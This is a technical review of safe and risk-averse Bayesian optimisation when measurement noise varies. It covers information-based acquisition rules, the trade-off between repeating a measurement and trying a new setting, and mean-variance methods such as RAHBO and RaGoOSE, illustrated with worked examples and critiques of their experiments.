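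Suppose σ²(x) is 0.4, the squared correlation is 0.5 and the predicted mean at z is exactly at the limit. At a quiet setting, where r(x) is 0.05, q is 0.44 and the gain is 0.167 nats. At a noisy setting, where r(x) is 0.5, q is 0.22 and the gain is 0.076 nats, or about half as much. A quiet setting with a squared correlation of only 0.25 would also have a q of 0.22, and so the same gain as the noisy one. Under a squared exponential kernel, before any measurements, that quiet setting would be about 1.18 lengthscales from z and the noisy one about 0.83.

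ISE still picks the noisy setting when it is related to a setting whose safety is more uncertain. If the quiet setting is related only to settings whose predicted means are two standard deviations from the limit, its gain is 0.032 nats. The noisy setting has a gain of 0.076 nats because it is related to a setting that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ranking the two by ½ ln(1 + σ²/r) would favour the quiet setting, with 1.10 nats against 0.29, because that formula does not include the safety limit.

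Step 5 maximises over x and z jointly, so a problem with ten parameters requires a search over twenty variables. Bottero and colleagues use gradient ascent from several starting points. In high dimensions they restrict each round's search to randomly chosen lines through the domain, a method called LineBO. Unlike the original SafeOpt, ISE needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant.

### What the theory covers

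ISE has the same safety guarantee as any other acquisition rule that uses the same safe set, because the guarantee comes from the confidence bounds that define that set. In their experiments, Bottero and colleagues set β to 2, as many practitioners do. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, about 5.5% of the trials chosen by ISE and 5.0% of those chosen by a SafeOpt-like rule were unsafe, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

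The paper also proves that ISE eventually reduces the posterior variance below any chosen value throughout the safe set, provided that the set stops growing and the predicted mean stays within fixed limits. The proof assumes constant Gaussian noise. The paper states that the results extend to varying noise but does not prove this.

Even with constant noise, the number of rounds in the theorem is far too large to be a practical guide. Suppose the predicted mean stays within 1 of the limit, the noise variance is 0.05 and the target posterior variance is 0.04. The formula then gives more than two million rounds, even if the largest information gain γ were only 1. In tests with constant noise, however, ISE expanded the safe set within 100 rounds.

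### A test with two noise levels

The 2022 paper includes an experiment on varying noise, with simulated functions of nine and ten parameters. The noise variance was 0.05 in the half of the domain where the first parameter was zero or above, and 0.5 in the other half. Each half had an equally high peak six units from the starting setting at the origin. The kernel lengthscale was 1.6, so each peak was almost four lengthscales away, and a search had to certify a long chain of settings to reach it.

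Along the straight line to either peak, the function dips twice to about 0.42 above the limit. If the predicted mean at these dips is correct and β is 2, certifying a setting there using only readings at that setting takes two readings in the quiet half and eleven in the noisy half. Readings at neighbouring settings would reduce both numbers, but the noisy path would still be much slower.

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with two other rules. The first was the exploration part of StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that expands the safe set before optimising. The second was similar but identified expanders from the GP's confidence bounds instead of a Lipschitz constant. Both rules choose the expander with the largest posterior variance, without considering the noise of the next reading. Every ten rounds, the researchers looked for the best setting in the current safe set and recorded how far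 its value fell short of the peak.

Averaged over 70 runs, ISE had a smaller shortfall than either of the other rules after the same number of rounds, in both nine and ten dimensions. It certified settings further from the origin, where the function was higher. The paper plots these results but does not summarize the difference numerically.

The model seems to have been given the true noise variances, since Bottero and colleagues attribute the result to ISE's use of "knowledge about the observation noise" and describe no step that estimates it. The experiment therefore shows how ISE performs with a correct r(x), but not with an r(x) learned from a few dozen readings.

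The test function also limits the conclusions. It never falls below 0.2, and the safety limit is zero, so every setting in the domain is safe. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a rule expands the safe set, but cannot show whether a rule expands it too fast. The two peaks are also equally high, so a search that stays in the less noisy half can still find the maximum. If the only high peak were in the noisier half, ISE would have to take noisy readings too, and its advantage would probably be smaller.

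The experiment also lacks a version with constant noise on the same functions, so part of ISE's advantage could come from another difference between the rules. In a separate two-dimensional test with constant noise, ISE performed about as well as the rule that uses the GP's confidence bounds. This suggests the noise term was important in the larger test, but the tests differ in too many ways to be sure. A SafeOpt-like rule that ranked expanders by ½ ln(1 + σ²/r) would have been a useful comparison, because it accounts for the noise without using ISE's safe-or-unsafe indicator.

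### Adding the search for the optimum

ISE explores but does not look for the best setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) combines it with max-value entropy search (MES), an existing rule that scores each setting by how much information a reading there would give about the highest value of the objective. ISE and MES scores are both in nats, so the combined method, ISE-BO, calculates both for every safe setting and measures at the setting with the highest score of either kind.

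For a single assumed value f* of the optimum, the MES gain is

θφ(θ)/(2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ), with θ = (f* − μ(x))/σ(x),

where φ is the density of a standard normal variable. The gain is 0.32 nats if the predicted mean is one standard deviation below f* and 0.078 if it is two standard deviations below. With the ISE gains calculated above, a search would first measure the promising setting at 0.32 nats. Once the best remaining candidate offered only 0.078, the search would turn to expanding the safe set if it could do so from the quiet setting, with a gain of 0.167, but not from the noisy one, with 0.076. Noise at the edge of the safe set can therefore delay expansion.

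This MES formula contains no noise variance, so it treats quiet and noisy settings alike. (The experiments used the version of MES in the BoTorch software library, which may handle noise differently.)

MES alone is not enough for a safe search. In 50 test problems where the objective and the constraint were unrelated functions, MES restricted to the safe set performed very poorly because it favored points near the edge of that set only when the optimum seemed to be there. ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed similarly to each other on these problems, which had constant noise.

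Bottero and colleagues repeated the noise experiment in four and six dimensions, with the same two noise levels and 30 runs, again using a function that is safe everywhere. ISE-BO again had a smaller average shortfall than the SafeOpt-like rules, which did better than MES restricted to the safe set. Unrestricted MES was fastest because it could measure anywhere.

According to the paper, the SafeOpt-like rules measured the two halves about equally often, so the higher noise kept them in a smaller region around the origin. In the two-setting example, by contrast, the largest-variance rule took ten noisy readings for every quiet one. The difference is probably due to the many unmeasured settings in four or six dimensions. Their posterior variance is high mainly because they are far from any data, so choosing by posterior variance alone does little to favor either half. The preference for noisy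 settings should become stronger when a search measures the same few settings repeatedly.

According to proofs in the 2024 paper, ISE eventually certifies every setting that a search can reach safely, and a simplified version of ISE-BO also learns the value of the best of these settings. The proofs assume constant noise and a finite number of settings.

Bottero and colleagues mention a parallel method called ITL, which chooses readings by how much information they give about the values of f in a target set. For a single target z, the standard formula for this information is −½ ln(1 − q), with the same q as in ISE. In the earlier example, the quiet reading gives 0.29 nats and the noisy one 0.13. These values do not depend on how close z is to the safety limit, so the choice of targets has to direct the search towards settings that could be safe.

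### Information-directed sampling

ISE ignores how well a setting performs while the engineer tests it. This is a disadvantage if the machine is in use during the search, because every poor trial has a cost. Kirschner and Krause balance that cost against information in a rule called information-directed sampling. In its simplest form, it picks the setting with the smallest value of

Δ(x)² / I(x),

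where I(x) is the information gain and Δ(x) is a cautious estimate of how far f(x) falls short of the optimum. The estimate is the highest upper confidence bound anywhere in the domain minus the lower confidence bound at x.

In one example, every option has two versions that perform identically but differ in noise, so the less noisy version is always the sensible choice. GP-UCB does not favor it, because its score μ(x) + βσ(x) does not include the noise of the next reading. Thompson sampling does not favor it either, because it draws a random function from the posterior and measures where that function is highest. Information-directed sampling picks the less noisy version because it has the same estimated shortfall and a higher information gain.

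The rule can also select a setting with a worse estimated result because measurements there are less noisy. Kirschner and Krause use I(x) = ln(1 + σ²(x)/r(x)), which is twice the information gain derived above. If σ² is 0.4 at both settings, I(x) is 2.20 at the quiet one and 0.59 at the noisy one. The rule then selects the quiet setting as long as its estimated shortfall is less than 1.93 times the noisy setting's.

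In an extreme case, the function is linear with d unknown coefficients, and d additional settings give almost noise-free readings but are not optimal. Measuring each of these settings once would reveal the whole function, but GP-UCB and Thompson sampling do not measure them because they do not look like possible optima.

The full version of the rule assigns probabilities to the settings and draws one at random, instead of choosing one directly. Kirschner and Krause prove that it never needs to randomise between more than two settings. They find that whether randomising helps depends strongly on how the user defines information.

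They also tested a second definition, which counts only information about the setting z with the highest upper confidence bound. This information is I(x) = −ln(1 − q), with the same q as in ISE. The search can then measure a less noisy neighbour of z instead of z itself.

The experiment used a linear function in three dimensions and 30 randomly chosen settings, with noise standard deviations between 0.1 and 1. All the methods that used these noise levels received them in advance. Over 500 trials, information-directed sampling with the second definition had lower total losses than both an ordinary UCB rule that assumed a noise standard deviation of 1 everywhere and a UCB rule that weighted each reading by its noise. The weighted UCB rule used the same estimates and confidence bounds as information-directed sampling, so this comparison separates the benefit of considering noise when choosing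 where to measure from that of weighting the readings correctly.

In a test with constant noise, the randomised rule with the first definition explored too much. Kirschner and Krause suggest this happened because the rule counts information about the whole function, including regions far from the optimum. The even split in the 22-reading example has a similar cause, since total information does not depend on what the engineer wants to know.

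Kirschner and Krause do not include a safety constraint. An engineer could restrict the rule to the safe set, but the shortfall and information would then cover only settings already certified as safe, so the search could stop expanding, as it did with restricted MES.

### If the noise estimate is wrong

ISE and information-directed sampling both need r(x) at settings the search has not yet tried, where the estimate may depend mostly on the prior.

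If the noise estimate is too high, the rule undervalues the setting. In the ISE example, assuming a noise variance of 0.5 where the true value is 0.05 lowers the gain from 0.167 to 0.076 nats. The search is then more likely to measure other settings first, which delays the readings that would correct the estimate. It may return to this setting once it has learned enough about the others, but a search of only a few dozen trials could end before then.

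Underestimating the noise at a setting is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a single noisy reading can then make the confidence bound far too narrow. The acquisition rule also favors other settings because the uncertainty at this one appears low, so the search may not take the further readings that would correct the bound.

Both rules score a measurement by the information it is expected to give about f, its optimum or its safety, and they treat the noise r(x) as known. Repeated measurements at the same setting can improve the estimate of r(x), but the formulas don't include this benefit, so the rules repeat a measurement only when it is expected to reveal more about f.

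## Repeating a measurement or moving on

A repeated measurement, or replicate, shows the noise directly. If k readings at one setting have the average ȳ, their sample variance is

s² = [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₖ − ȳ)²] / (k − 1).

Repeated readings at x all contain the same true value f(x), which cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Their sample variance therefore estimates the noise variance r(x) correctly on average, whatever the GP predicts. Estimates from single measurements rely on residuals from a fitted mean. Averaging k readings also gives a better estimate of f(x), because it reduces the noise variance to r(x)/k.

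The sample variance of a few repeated readings is an imprecise estimate of the noise variance. With Gaussian noise, its relative standard error is √(2/(k − 1)) for k readings at the same setting, or 47% for ten. About one time in eight, ten readings give an estimate below half the true variance. Reducing this error to 20% takes 51 readings, and reducing it to 10% takes 201.

### Working with averages

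Repeats also make the GP cheaper to compute. Suppose an engineer has n readings at m distinct settings, with aᵢ readings at the i-th setting. Binois and Gramacy, in *hetGP*, a guide to the software of that name, replace the n readings with the m averages:

μ(x) = kₘ(x)ᵀ (Kₘ + diag(r(xᵢ)/aᵢ))⁻¹ ȳ,

where ȳ is now the list of averages. The posterior variance uses the same matrix. For a given kernel and given noise variances, both results are identical to those from the full data, but the cost of the matrix inversion grows with the cube of m instead of the cube of n. In one example, Binois and Gramacy fitted 10,347 simulated epidemics at 200 distinct settings in about three seconds. Inverting a matrix for all the readings would take roughly 140,000 times as much arithmetic.

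The averages alone are not enough to fit the noise, so hetGP also keeps the scatter within each setting. An older method, stochastic kriging, treats the sample variance at each setting as if it were the true variance. Its developers recommend at least ten readings at every setting, which is more than many experiments can collect. In hetGP, each distinct setting has its own unknown noise variance, and a second GP links these variances, so the noise estimate for a setting with one or two readings also draws on neighbouring settings. The software requires no minimum number of repeats. By default, it can return a constant-noise model if varying noise does not improve the fit of the main GP, which is a useful safeguard when data are scarce.

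### When a repeat is worth more than a new setting

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, choose each reading to minimise the posterior variance averaged over the domain. With r(x) known, a reading at x lowers this average by

A(x) / (σ²(x) + r(x)),

where A(x) is the squared posterior covariance between f(x) and f(z), averaged over all settings z. The formula is the same for new and already measured settings. If B is the reduction from the best available repeat, repeating is the best choice when every other setting satisfies

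r(x) ≥ A(x)/B − σ²(x).

Suppose the engineer has taken one reading at a setting with noise variance r = 0.5 and prior variance 1. A second reading there lowers the posterior variance from 0.33 to 0.20, a reduction of 0.13. A reading at an unrelated, untried setting lowers the variance there by 1/(1 + r), so the repeat is better only if the noise variance at the untried setting exceeds 6.5. But if neighbouring readings have already reduced the variance at the untried setting to 0.2, the repeat is better whenever the noise variance there exceeds 0.1 (ignoring the remaining correlations with other settings). Repeats therefore become more attractive as the readings cover the domain. A repeat can also be the better choice when the noise is constant, most often at the edges of the domain.

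This one-step rule rarely picks an exact repeat, because a very close setting is usually about as good. The software lets the user choose a small distance, and it repeats the existing setting if the new one would be closer than that. A more basic problem is that the rule ignores later readings, which could include repeats at the new setting.

Binois and colleagues therefore look several readings ahead. For a horizon of h, each round works as follows.

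1. The software forms h + 1 plans, each with one new setting and h repeats. The plans differ in when the new setting comes.
2. It optimises the settings in each plan and calculates the average posterior variance at the end.
3. The engineer carries out only the first reading of the best plan.
4. The software updates the model, including the noise estimates, and starts again.

In an example with h = 3, the best plan began with three repeats and ended with the new setting, so the next reading was a repeat. The software can compare plans without guessing future readings because the posterior variance does not depend on them when the noise estimates are held fixed. Holding the estimates fixed also leaves out the benefit of learning r(x), so repeats are chosen to improve the predicted mean, and a better noise estimate is a by-product.

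Longer horizons tend to produce more repeats. The user can fix h, adjust it to keep the number of distinct settings manageable, or let it adapt to the noise. The adaptive version calculates an ideal number of readings for each setting, proportional to √r(x) times a factor for how much the setting influences predictions elsewhere. It then picks a setting at random and sets h to the number of readings that setting is below its ideal. The square root matches the 22-reading example in the previous section, where dividing the readings in proportion to √r(x) minimized average variance.

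### Results with the look-ahead rule

Binois and Gramacy tested the rule on a function of one variable whose noise standard deviation ranged from about 0.12 to 0.91. With the horizon fixed at h = 5, the 500 readings covered 69 distinct settings, and both the settings and the repeats were denser where the noise was high. With the adaptive horizon, the readings covered 88 settings. The typical error of the predicted mean was 0.040 with the fixed horizon and 0.054 with the adaptive one. The fixed horizon also did better on a score that includes the predicted variance, 0.93 against 0.60, although they say the adaptive version usually scores better. One run of each is not enough to show which horizon is better.

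A larger test used an inventory simulation with eight target stock levels as inputs. The comparison design had 1,000 random settings with one to ten runs at each, 5,594 in total. The adaptive rule used 2,000 runs, 36% as many, at 1,194 settings and predicted new results slightly better, with a score of 3.62 against 3.40. However, the computation took almost 11 hours instead of 2.4, so the saving in runs matters only if each run is slow. The test does not isolate the benefit of choosing repeats well, because the adaptive rule also chose better new settings.

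Binois and Gramacy also applied look-ahead to finding where a function crosses a threshold, a task similar to finding the edge of a safe set. The search took 500 readings at 147 distinct settings, many of them near the crossings. Where a crossing lay in a noisy area, the readings were more spread out and included fewer repeats. Exact repeats are not always needed where noise is high, because readings at nearby settings can also average it out. The search had no safety constraint and could measure on both sides of the threshold.

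### Including uncertainty about the noise

The hetGP rule uses its current noise estimates as if they were correct. Huang and Wong instead keep averaging over noise curves and kernel parameters when they choose the next reading. Their criterion is the variance of f averaged over the domain, including the variance due to differences between plausible models. They choose from a fixed list of settings that includes those already measured, so they compare repeats directly with new settings.

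This criterion, too, leaves out any improvement a repeat would make to the noise estimate, because it updates the predicted means for a hypothetical reading but not the probabilities of the noise curves.

Huang and Wong compared their method with adaptive hetGP and other alternatives on three simulated functions, repeating each experiment 100 times. In five dimensions, with 50 initial readings and 200 chosen ones, their method had the lowest errors for both the mean and the noise, and its intervals' coverage was close to the intended 95%. In two dimensions, hetGP had the lowest final error for the mean, but its intervals for the mean contained the true value too rarely, which is a serious fault for safe exploration.

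hetGP may have predicted the mean more accurately because it tried more new settings, while the fully Bayesian method repeated settings more often. Versions of hetGP with fixed horizons of 3 and 4, which favour repeats, had notably larger errors on this function. A constant-noise version of the Bayesian method, which strongly favoured new settings, also predicted the mean fairly well despite poor noise estimates. Too many repeats can therefore make the predicted mean less accurate, even if they improve the noise estimates.

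In another test, Huang and Wong kept the full Bayesian fit but chose each reading using single estimates of the noise and parameters. The error of the mean rose in all three examples, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions, so part of the full method's benefit comes from better choices of where to measure. But the full method took 81 minutes for the five-dimensional search, using 24 processor cores for part of the work, while hetGP took 7 minutes on one core.

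### Repeats near a safety limit

None of these rules includes a safety constraint, and the risk of a repeat depends on what the constraint covers. If it applies to the average outcome and f(x) is known to be above the limit, fifty runs at x are as safe as one. The only drawback of repeating is then the time it takes, and repeats raise the lower confidence bound, which can certify neighbouring settings as safe.

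If the constraint applies to each outcome, every repeat could breach it. At a setting with a 1% risk of a breach per run, the 51 runs needed to estimate the noise variance to within 20% carry a 40% risk of at least one breach.

Even after those runs, the noise estimate is uncertain enough to affect the safety margin. Suppose an engineer estimates the noise standard deviation as s from k readings and sets the margin to 2.33s, using the earlier formula for a 1% risk per run. The average risk is then higher than 1%, because s can be too small. The table assumes Gaussian noise and ignores any error in the estimated mean.

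| Readings at the setting | Relative standard error of s² | Average risk per run with a margin of 2.33s | Margin needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 13% | 31.8s |
| 5 | 71% | 4.0% | 3.75s |
| 10 | 47% | 2.3% | 2.82s |
| 20 | 32% | 1.6% | 2.54s |
| 50 | 20% | 1.2% | 2.40s |

Two readings alone are almost useless for setting a margin, but ten are enough to set a usable one if the engineer widens it by about a fifth. A model that combines readings from neighbouring settings can work with fewer repeats if the noise changes slowly from one setting to the next.

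Repeating a measurement is safest well inside the safe set. If the average at a setting is four noise standard deviations above the safety limit, ten runs there have a 0.03% risk of a breach. But those runs measure the noise at that setting, and the engineer most needs to know the noise near the edge of the safe set, where each run is riskier.

Near the edge, repeating one run at a time is better than committing to a batch. In the earlier example of a search entering a noisy region, the model's noise variance was 0.05 but the true value was 0.5, and each run had a 23% chance of a breach. A batch of ten would have a 93% chance of at least one breach, compared with 41% for two runs. About half the time, the first two readings would differ by more than twice the standard deviation the model predicts for their difference, and the engineer could then retreat to safer settings before taking the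 other eight.

### Fixed repeats and single measurements

A fixed number of repeats at every setting is easy to plan but often wastes trials. With a budget of 100 trials, ten runs per setting leave only ten distinct settings, fewer than the 16 needed to try every combination of a high and a low value for four gains. RaGoOSE, the method König and colleagues used on the positioning axis, also measures each setting ten times.

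A fixed batch wastes the most trials where the noise is low. At the quiet setting in the two-setting example, the first reading reduces the posterior variance from 1 to 0.048, and the next nine reduce it only to 0.005. Any one of those nine trials would have been far more informative at an unrelated, untried setting. A fixed batch makes more sense if changing the setting is hard and repeating a run is easy, or if the engineer needs separate noise estimates at a few representative settings before the search begins.

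One measurement per point is often enough when the noise is small compared with the changes in f. In their earthquake study, Huang and Wong ran 20 initial simulations, then chose 200 more from 720 combinations of a building's mass and stiffness ratios. The estimated noise was low, and their method measured most of the chosen combinations only once. Routinely repeating such slow simulations would have taken a very long time.

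Some early repeats can still be useful, because a model fitted to a few single readings may wrongly estimate the noise as zero. To avoid this, Binois and Gramacy started their optimisation and threshold searches with three readings at each of ten settings, then used the look-ahead rule to choose where to repeat.

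## Trading performance against noise

Two controllers can have nearly the same average tracking error even though one is much more consistent from run to run. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation considers only the average, so it rates them about equally. An engineer may prefer the more consistent controller, even if its average error is slightly larger.

### A cost that includes the noise

The mean-variance objective expresses this preference. If f(x) is an average cost such as the tracking error, so that lower is better, the engineer minimises

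f(x) + α r(x),

where α, which is zero or positive, sets how much the noise variance counts. Suppose a noisy setting (r = 0.5) has an average cost of 2.0 and a quiet one (r = 0.05) has an average cost of 2.3. The quiet setting is better if α is above 0.67.

Choosing α is difficult because the variance has different units from the cost. Multiplying all costs by ten multiplies the averages by ten but the variances by a hundred. With α = 0.5, the noisy setting scores better on the original scale (2.25 against 2.33) but worse on the new one (45 against 25.5). Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, name this as a limitation of the objective and add that the objective does not directly target rare, very bad outcomes.

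Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does target them, since it is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. With Gaussian noise this average is f(x) + 2.06 √r(x), which is 3.46 for the noisy setting above and 2.76 for the quiet one. Changing units multiplies both values by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes its method as the first for CVaR with a convergence guarantee that does not require the correct kernel parameters in advance.

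Neither objective replaces a safety constraint, because a low enough average cost can outweigh any amount of noise and neither formula keeps a trial within a limit.

Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation*, used an earlier form of the idea, a weighted sum of the cost and the noise level. They adapted expected improvement (EI), an acquisition rule that scores a setting by how much a reading there should improve on the best result so far. Their first version multiplies EI by

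1 − γ√r(x) / √(σ²(x) + γ²r(x)),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ is 1 and the posterior variance σ² is 0.4, this factor is 0.67 at the quiet setting and 0.25 at the noisy one. The second version subtracts a multiple of √r(x) from EI. EI shrinks as the search progresses but the noise does not, so this version can end up choosing the quietest settings regardless of their cost.

Both versions did better than constant-noise methods on two synthetic functions, with 50 random starts each. On a data set of 642 molecules, where the noise was small compared with the differences between molecules, they were only very marginally better at finding low-noise candidates. Both treat the estimated noise as correct, and Griffiths and colleagues leave exploring the noise to future work.

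### RAHBO

Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021) added this exploration in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, RAHBO, uses one GP to model the average and another to model the noise variance. They describe it for maximizing a reward, but when minimizing a cost, each round works as follows.

1. The engineer runs the chosen setting k times and calculates the average and the sample variance.
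2. The variance GP is fitted to the sample variances and gives a lower and an upper confidence bound on r(x), lcb_r(x) and ucb_r(x).
3. The cost GP is fitted to the averages. For the average at xᵢ, it assumes a noise variance of ucb_r(xᵢ)/k, and ucb_r is capped at a known maximum, r_max.
4. The next setting is the one with the smallest value of lcb_f(x) + α·lcb_r(x), where lcb_f is the lower confidence bound on the cost.

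At the end, RAHBO recommends the tried setting with the smallest value of ucb_f(x) + α·ucb_r(x).

RAHBO uses the upper bound on the noise in step 3 because underestimating the noise would make the confidence bounds on the cost too narrow. It uses the lower bound in step 4 because overestimating the noise could keep the search away from a good setting. If the noise at a setting turns out to be high, the lower bound there rises and the search moves to other settings.

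The upper bound can be very cautious. The variance GP requires a value for the variance of the error in each sample variance, and Makarova and colleagues suggest the worst case, 2r_max²/(k − 1). With r_max = 0.5 and k = 10, this gives the error a standard deviation of 0.24, while the true value at a setting with r = 0.05 is 0.024. If the prior on the noise is vague, the estimate plus two standard deviations then exceeds r_max, so the bound is capped at r_max. As a result, the cost GP gives ten quiet runs only as much weight as it would give one run if their noise were known. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.1, twice the true value of r, would take about 89 such batches at that setting. In their experiments, Makarova and colleagues instead fitted the parameters of both GPs to initial data.

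The lower bound on the noise variance can be negative, because the second GP models the variance itself instead of its logarithm and the published rule does not cut the bound off at zero. With α = 100, a lower bound of −0.01 improves a setting's score by 1, even though a variance cannot be negative.

### The regret guarantee

The regret of a round is the difference between f(x) + α r(x) at the setting tried and at the best setting. Makarova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total over T rounds is at most

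kβ_f √(2Tγ / ln(1 + k/r_max)) + αkβ_r √(2TΓ / ln(1 + 1/R²)),

where β_f and β_r are the confidence multipliers of the two GPs, γ and Γ are the largest information gains about f and r, and R² is the largest variance assumed for the error of a sample variance. For the usual kernels, this total grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. The second term is the cost of learning the noise and disappears when α is zero. More repeats make each round more expensive, but they also make the variance estimates more precise.

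The theorem requires r(x) to be smooth in the same sense as f, and the errors of the sample variances to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Gaussian noise, the most common noise model, violates the second condition because its sample variances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore covers bounded noise but not Gaussian noise.

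### What RAHBO achieved

Makarova and colleagues tested RAHBO on a sine curve with two equally good optima and on the Branin function, a standard test problem with three, with noise that differed between the optima. In both tests, GP-UCB, which does not account for risk, used a GP with varying noise but concentrated on the noisiest optimum, where uncertainty falls most slowly. RAHBO tended towards the quieter optima, and on the sine curve its final recommendations also had good average values.

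Makarova and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a simulation of SwissFEL, a Swiss X-ray laser that operators have to retune during experiments. They used a neural network trained on real measurements as the simulation and modelled the noise from the squared residuals. Over 15 repetitions, each with four parameters and 200 rounds, RAHBO's recommended settings had much lower noise variance than GP-UCB's and only slightly lower pulse energy.

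GP-UCB is not designed to reduce noise, so this difference is expected. A fairer baseline first estimated the noise across the domain and then optimised the mean-variance objective using those estimates. This baseline also avoided noisy settings on the simulated laser, which suggests that much of the noise reduction comes from the objective rather than from learning the noise during the search.

In another test, the researchers used RAHBO and GP-UCB to tune a classifier that detects credit card fraud. The two methods reached similar average accuracy, but RAHBO's results varied less across five validation periods.

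### RaGoOSE

RAHBO can try any setting, including a dangerous one. König and colleagues therefore combined it with GoOSE, a safe search method that some of them had already applied to motion systems. Unlike SafeOpt, GoOSE expands the safe set only towards a particular setting selected for testing.

The combined method, RaGoOSE, uses three GPs: one for the tracking cost f, one for its noise variance r, and one for a vibration measure q that must not exceed a limit h. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe.

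1. The safe set contains all settings where the upper confidence bound on q is at most h.
2. Along the edge of this set, RaGoOSE keeps the settings where q is still uncertain. These are the possible expanders.
3. It forms an optimistic safe set of settings that an expander might help to certify. A setting x belongs to it if some expander z satisfies lcb_q(z) + G·d(z, x) + ε ≤ h, where lcb_q is the lower confidence bound on q, G is the estimated slope of q at z, d is the distance and ε is a margin for uncertainty.
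4. Among the safe and optimistically safe settings, the target is the one with the smallest value of lcb_f(x) + α·lcb_r(x).
5. If the target is in the safe set, the engineer runs it k times. Otherwise the engineer runs the nearest expander that could help to certify it k times.
6. RaGoOSE updates the three GPs and returns to step 1. It keeps the same target until the engineer has measured it.

At the end, it recommends the safe setting with the smallest ucb_f(x) + α·ucb_r(x). König and colleagues set β to 3 for all three GPs.

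The varying noise affects how RaGoOSE weights the cost readings and which target it picks, but not the safe set, because the GP for q assumes constant noise. The expansion in step 5 also does not account for the varying noise, so the search may run a noisy edge setting ten times on the way to a low-noise target.

### The synthetic test

The first test used a cost function with three equally low points. One violated the safety constraint, one was safe with low noise, and one was safe with high noise. König and colleagues compared RaGoOSE with GoOSE and with a constrained optimisation method that does not restrict its trials to a safe set. They ran each method 30 times, with 200 rounds per run and ten cost measurements per round.

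| | RaGoOSE | GoOSE | Constrained optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the chosen point | −0.999 | −0.987 | −0.999 |
| Noise variance at the chosen point | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Constraint violations | 0.03% | 0.07% | 7.90% |
| Optimisation time (seconds) | 68.6 | 28.4 | 21.4 |

RaGoOSE found points that performed as well as those found by GoOSE and the constrained method, with about 40% less noise variance than GoOSE's and about 30% less than the constrained method's. The penalty was necessary for this result, because with α = 0 RaGoOSE still modelled the noise but did not settle on the low-noise optimum. Final regret was lowest with α = 50, but König and colleagues also used a weight of 50 to calculate the regret, which favours that value.

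The safety figures are less informative. If each round counts once, 30 searches of 200 rounds give 6,000 chances of a violation, so 0.03% is about two violations and 0.07% about four. If the two methods were equally safe, six violations would split at least this unevenly about 69% of the time. Both methods model the constraint's noise as constant, and in this test it was, so the experiment does not show what happens when that noise varies. The constrained method had far more violations, about 470, because it lacks a safe set.

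### Tuning the positioning axis

König and colleagues then simulated the positioning axis with two adjustable gains and added noise whose variance rose a hundredfold when one gain exceeded 1,200. Over ten repetitions, RaGoOSE quickly found good but noisy settings with both α = 0 and α = 100. With α = 100, it later found less noisy ones. Only α differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the penalty led RaGoOSE to the less noisy settings, although the researchers added the noise themselves.

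The experiment on the real axis consisted of one search for each value of α. Each search started from manually tuned gains and had 100 rounds of ten runs. The results were compared with those of the built-in tuner, which balances speed of response against stability margins.

| | RaGoOSE, α = 0 | RaGoOSE, α = 100 | Built-in tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error (nm) | 2.459 | 2.543 | 4.987 |
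| Noise variance (nm²) | 0.0092 | 0.0083 | 0.0058 |
| Tracking error + 100 × noise variance | 3.378 | 3.378 | 5.570 |
| Acceleration feedforward gain | 0.83 | 0.815 | 0 |

RaGoOSE halved the average tracking error on real hardware without any observed violation of the vibration limit. This result is useful, but it does not show that modelling the noise was the cause.

The two searches ended with similar gains, and their scores on the mean-variance objective with α = 100 are the same to three decimal places. König and colleagues explain that the settings with the best average performance on this axis also happen to have low noise. The search with α = 100 avoided noisy settings that the search with α = 0 tried, but the final noise variances differ by only 9%, far less than the 47% relative standard error of a variance estimated from ten runs.

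Setting α to zero removes the penalty but keeps the noise model, so neither search is a constant-noise baseline. König and colleagues credit the noise model with the improvement over the built-in tuner, but the feedforward gain is another plausible reason. The built-in tuner left this gain at zero, while both searches raised it to about 0.8. Running GoOSE on the same four gains would have distinguished between these explanations.

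The built-in tuner's setting had the lowest noise variance of the three, but its average error is so much larger that an engineer would prefer it to both of the others only with an α of about 970 or more. The run-to-run standard deviation is below 0.1 nm at all three settings, so noise is a minor part of the tracking error here.

It is reassuring that no violations occurred in 200 rounds, but this doesn't rule out a low violation rate. If the rounds were independent, a true rate of up to about 1.5% per round would still be compatible with this result.

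Estimating the variance also takes time. With ten runs per setting, one round on the axis took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for GoOSE. A search of 100 rounds therefore takes about 53 minutes, long enough for GoOSE to complete 2,000 rounds. A comparison over equal time could favour GoOSE, especially on a machine where the best settings already have little noise.

### When avoiding noise is a mistake

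A noise penalty can steer a search away from the settings with the best average performance, and Che and colleagues warn that a large α can prevent the search from exploring them at all. This is partly intended when inconsistent runs cause losses, because the setting with the best average is then not the best one to use. RAHBO limits this risk by penalising only the lower bound on the noise, so it does not reject an untried setting just because its noise might be high.

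Giving up performance for lower noise has no benefit if the noise comes from the sensor. The choice of α therefore depends on the source of the noise, which the GP cannot identify from the readings alone.

Noise can even be desirable. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of solar cell materials whose quality varies between identical attempts to make them. If repeating the synthesis is cheap, a researcher can make many samples and keep the best. With Gaussian noise, the best of ten samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is a gain of 1.09 if the noise variance r is 0.5 but only 0.34 if r is 0.05. A controller's bad runs can't be discarded in this way, because every run affects the machine.

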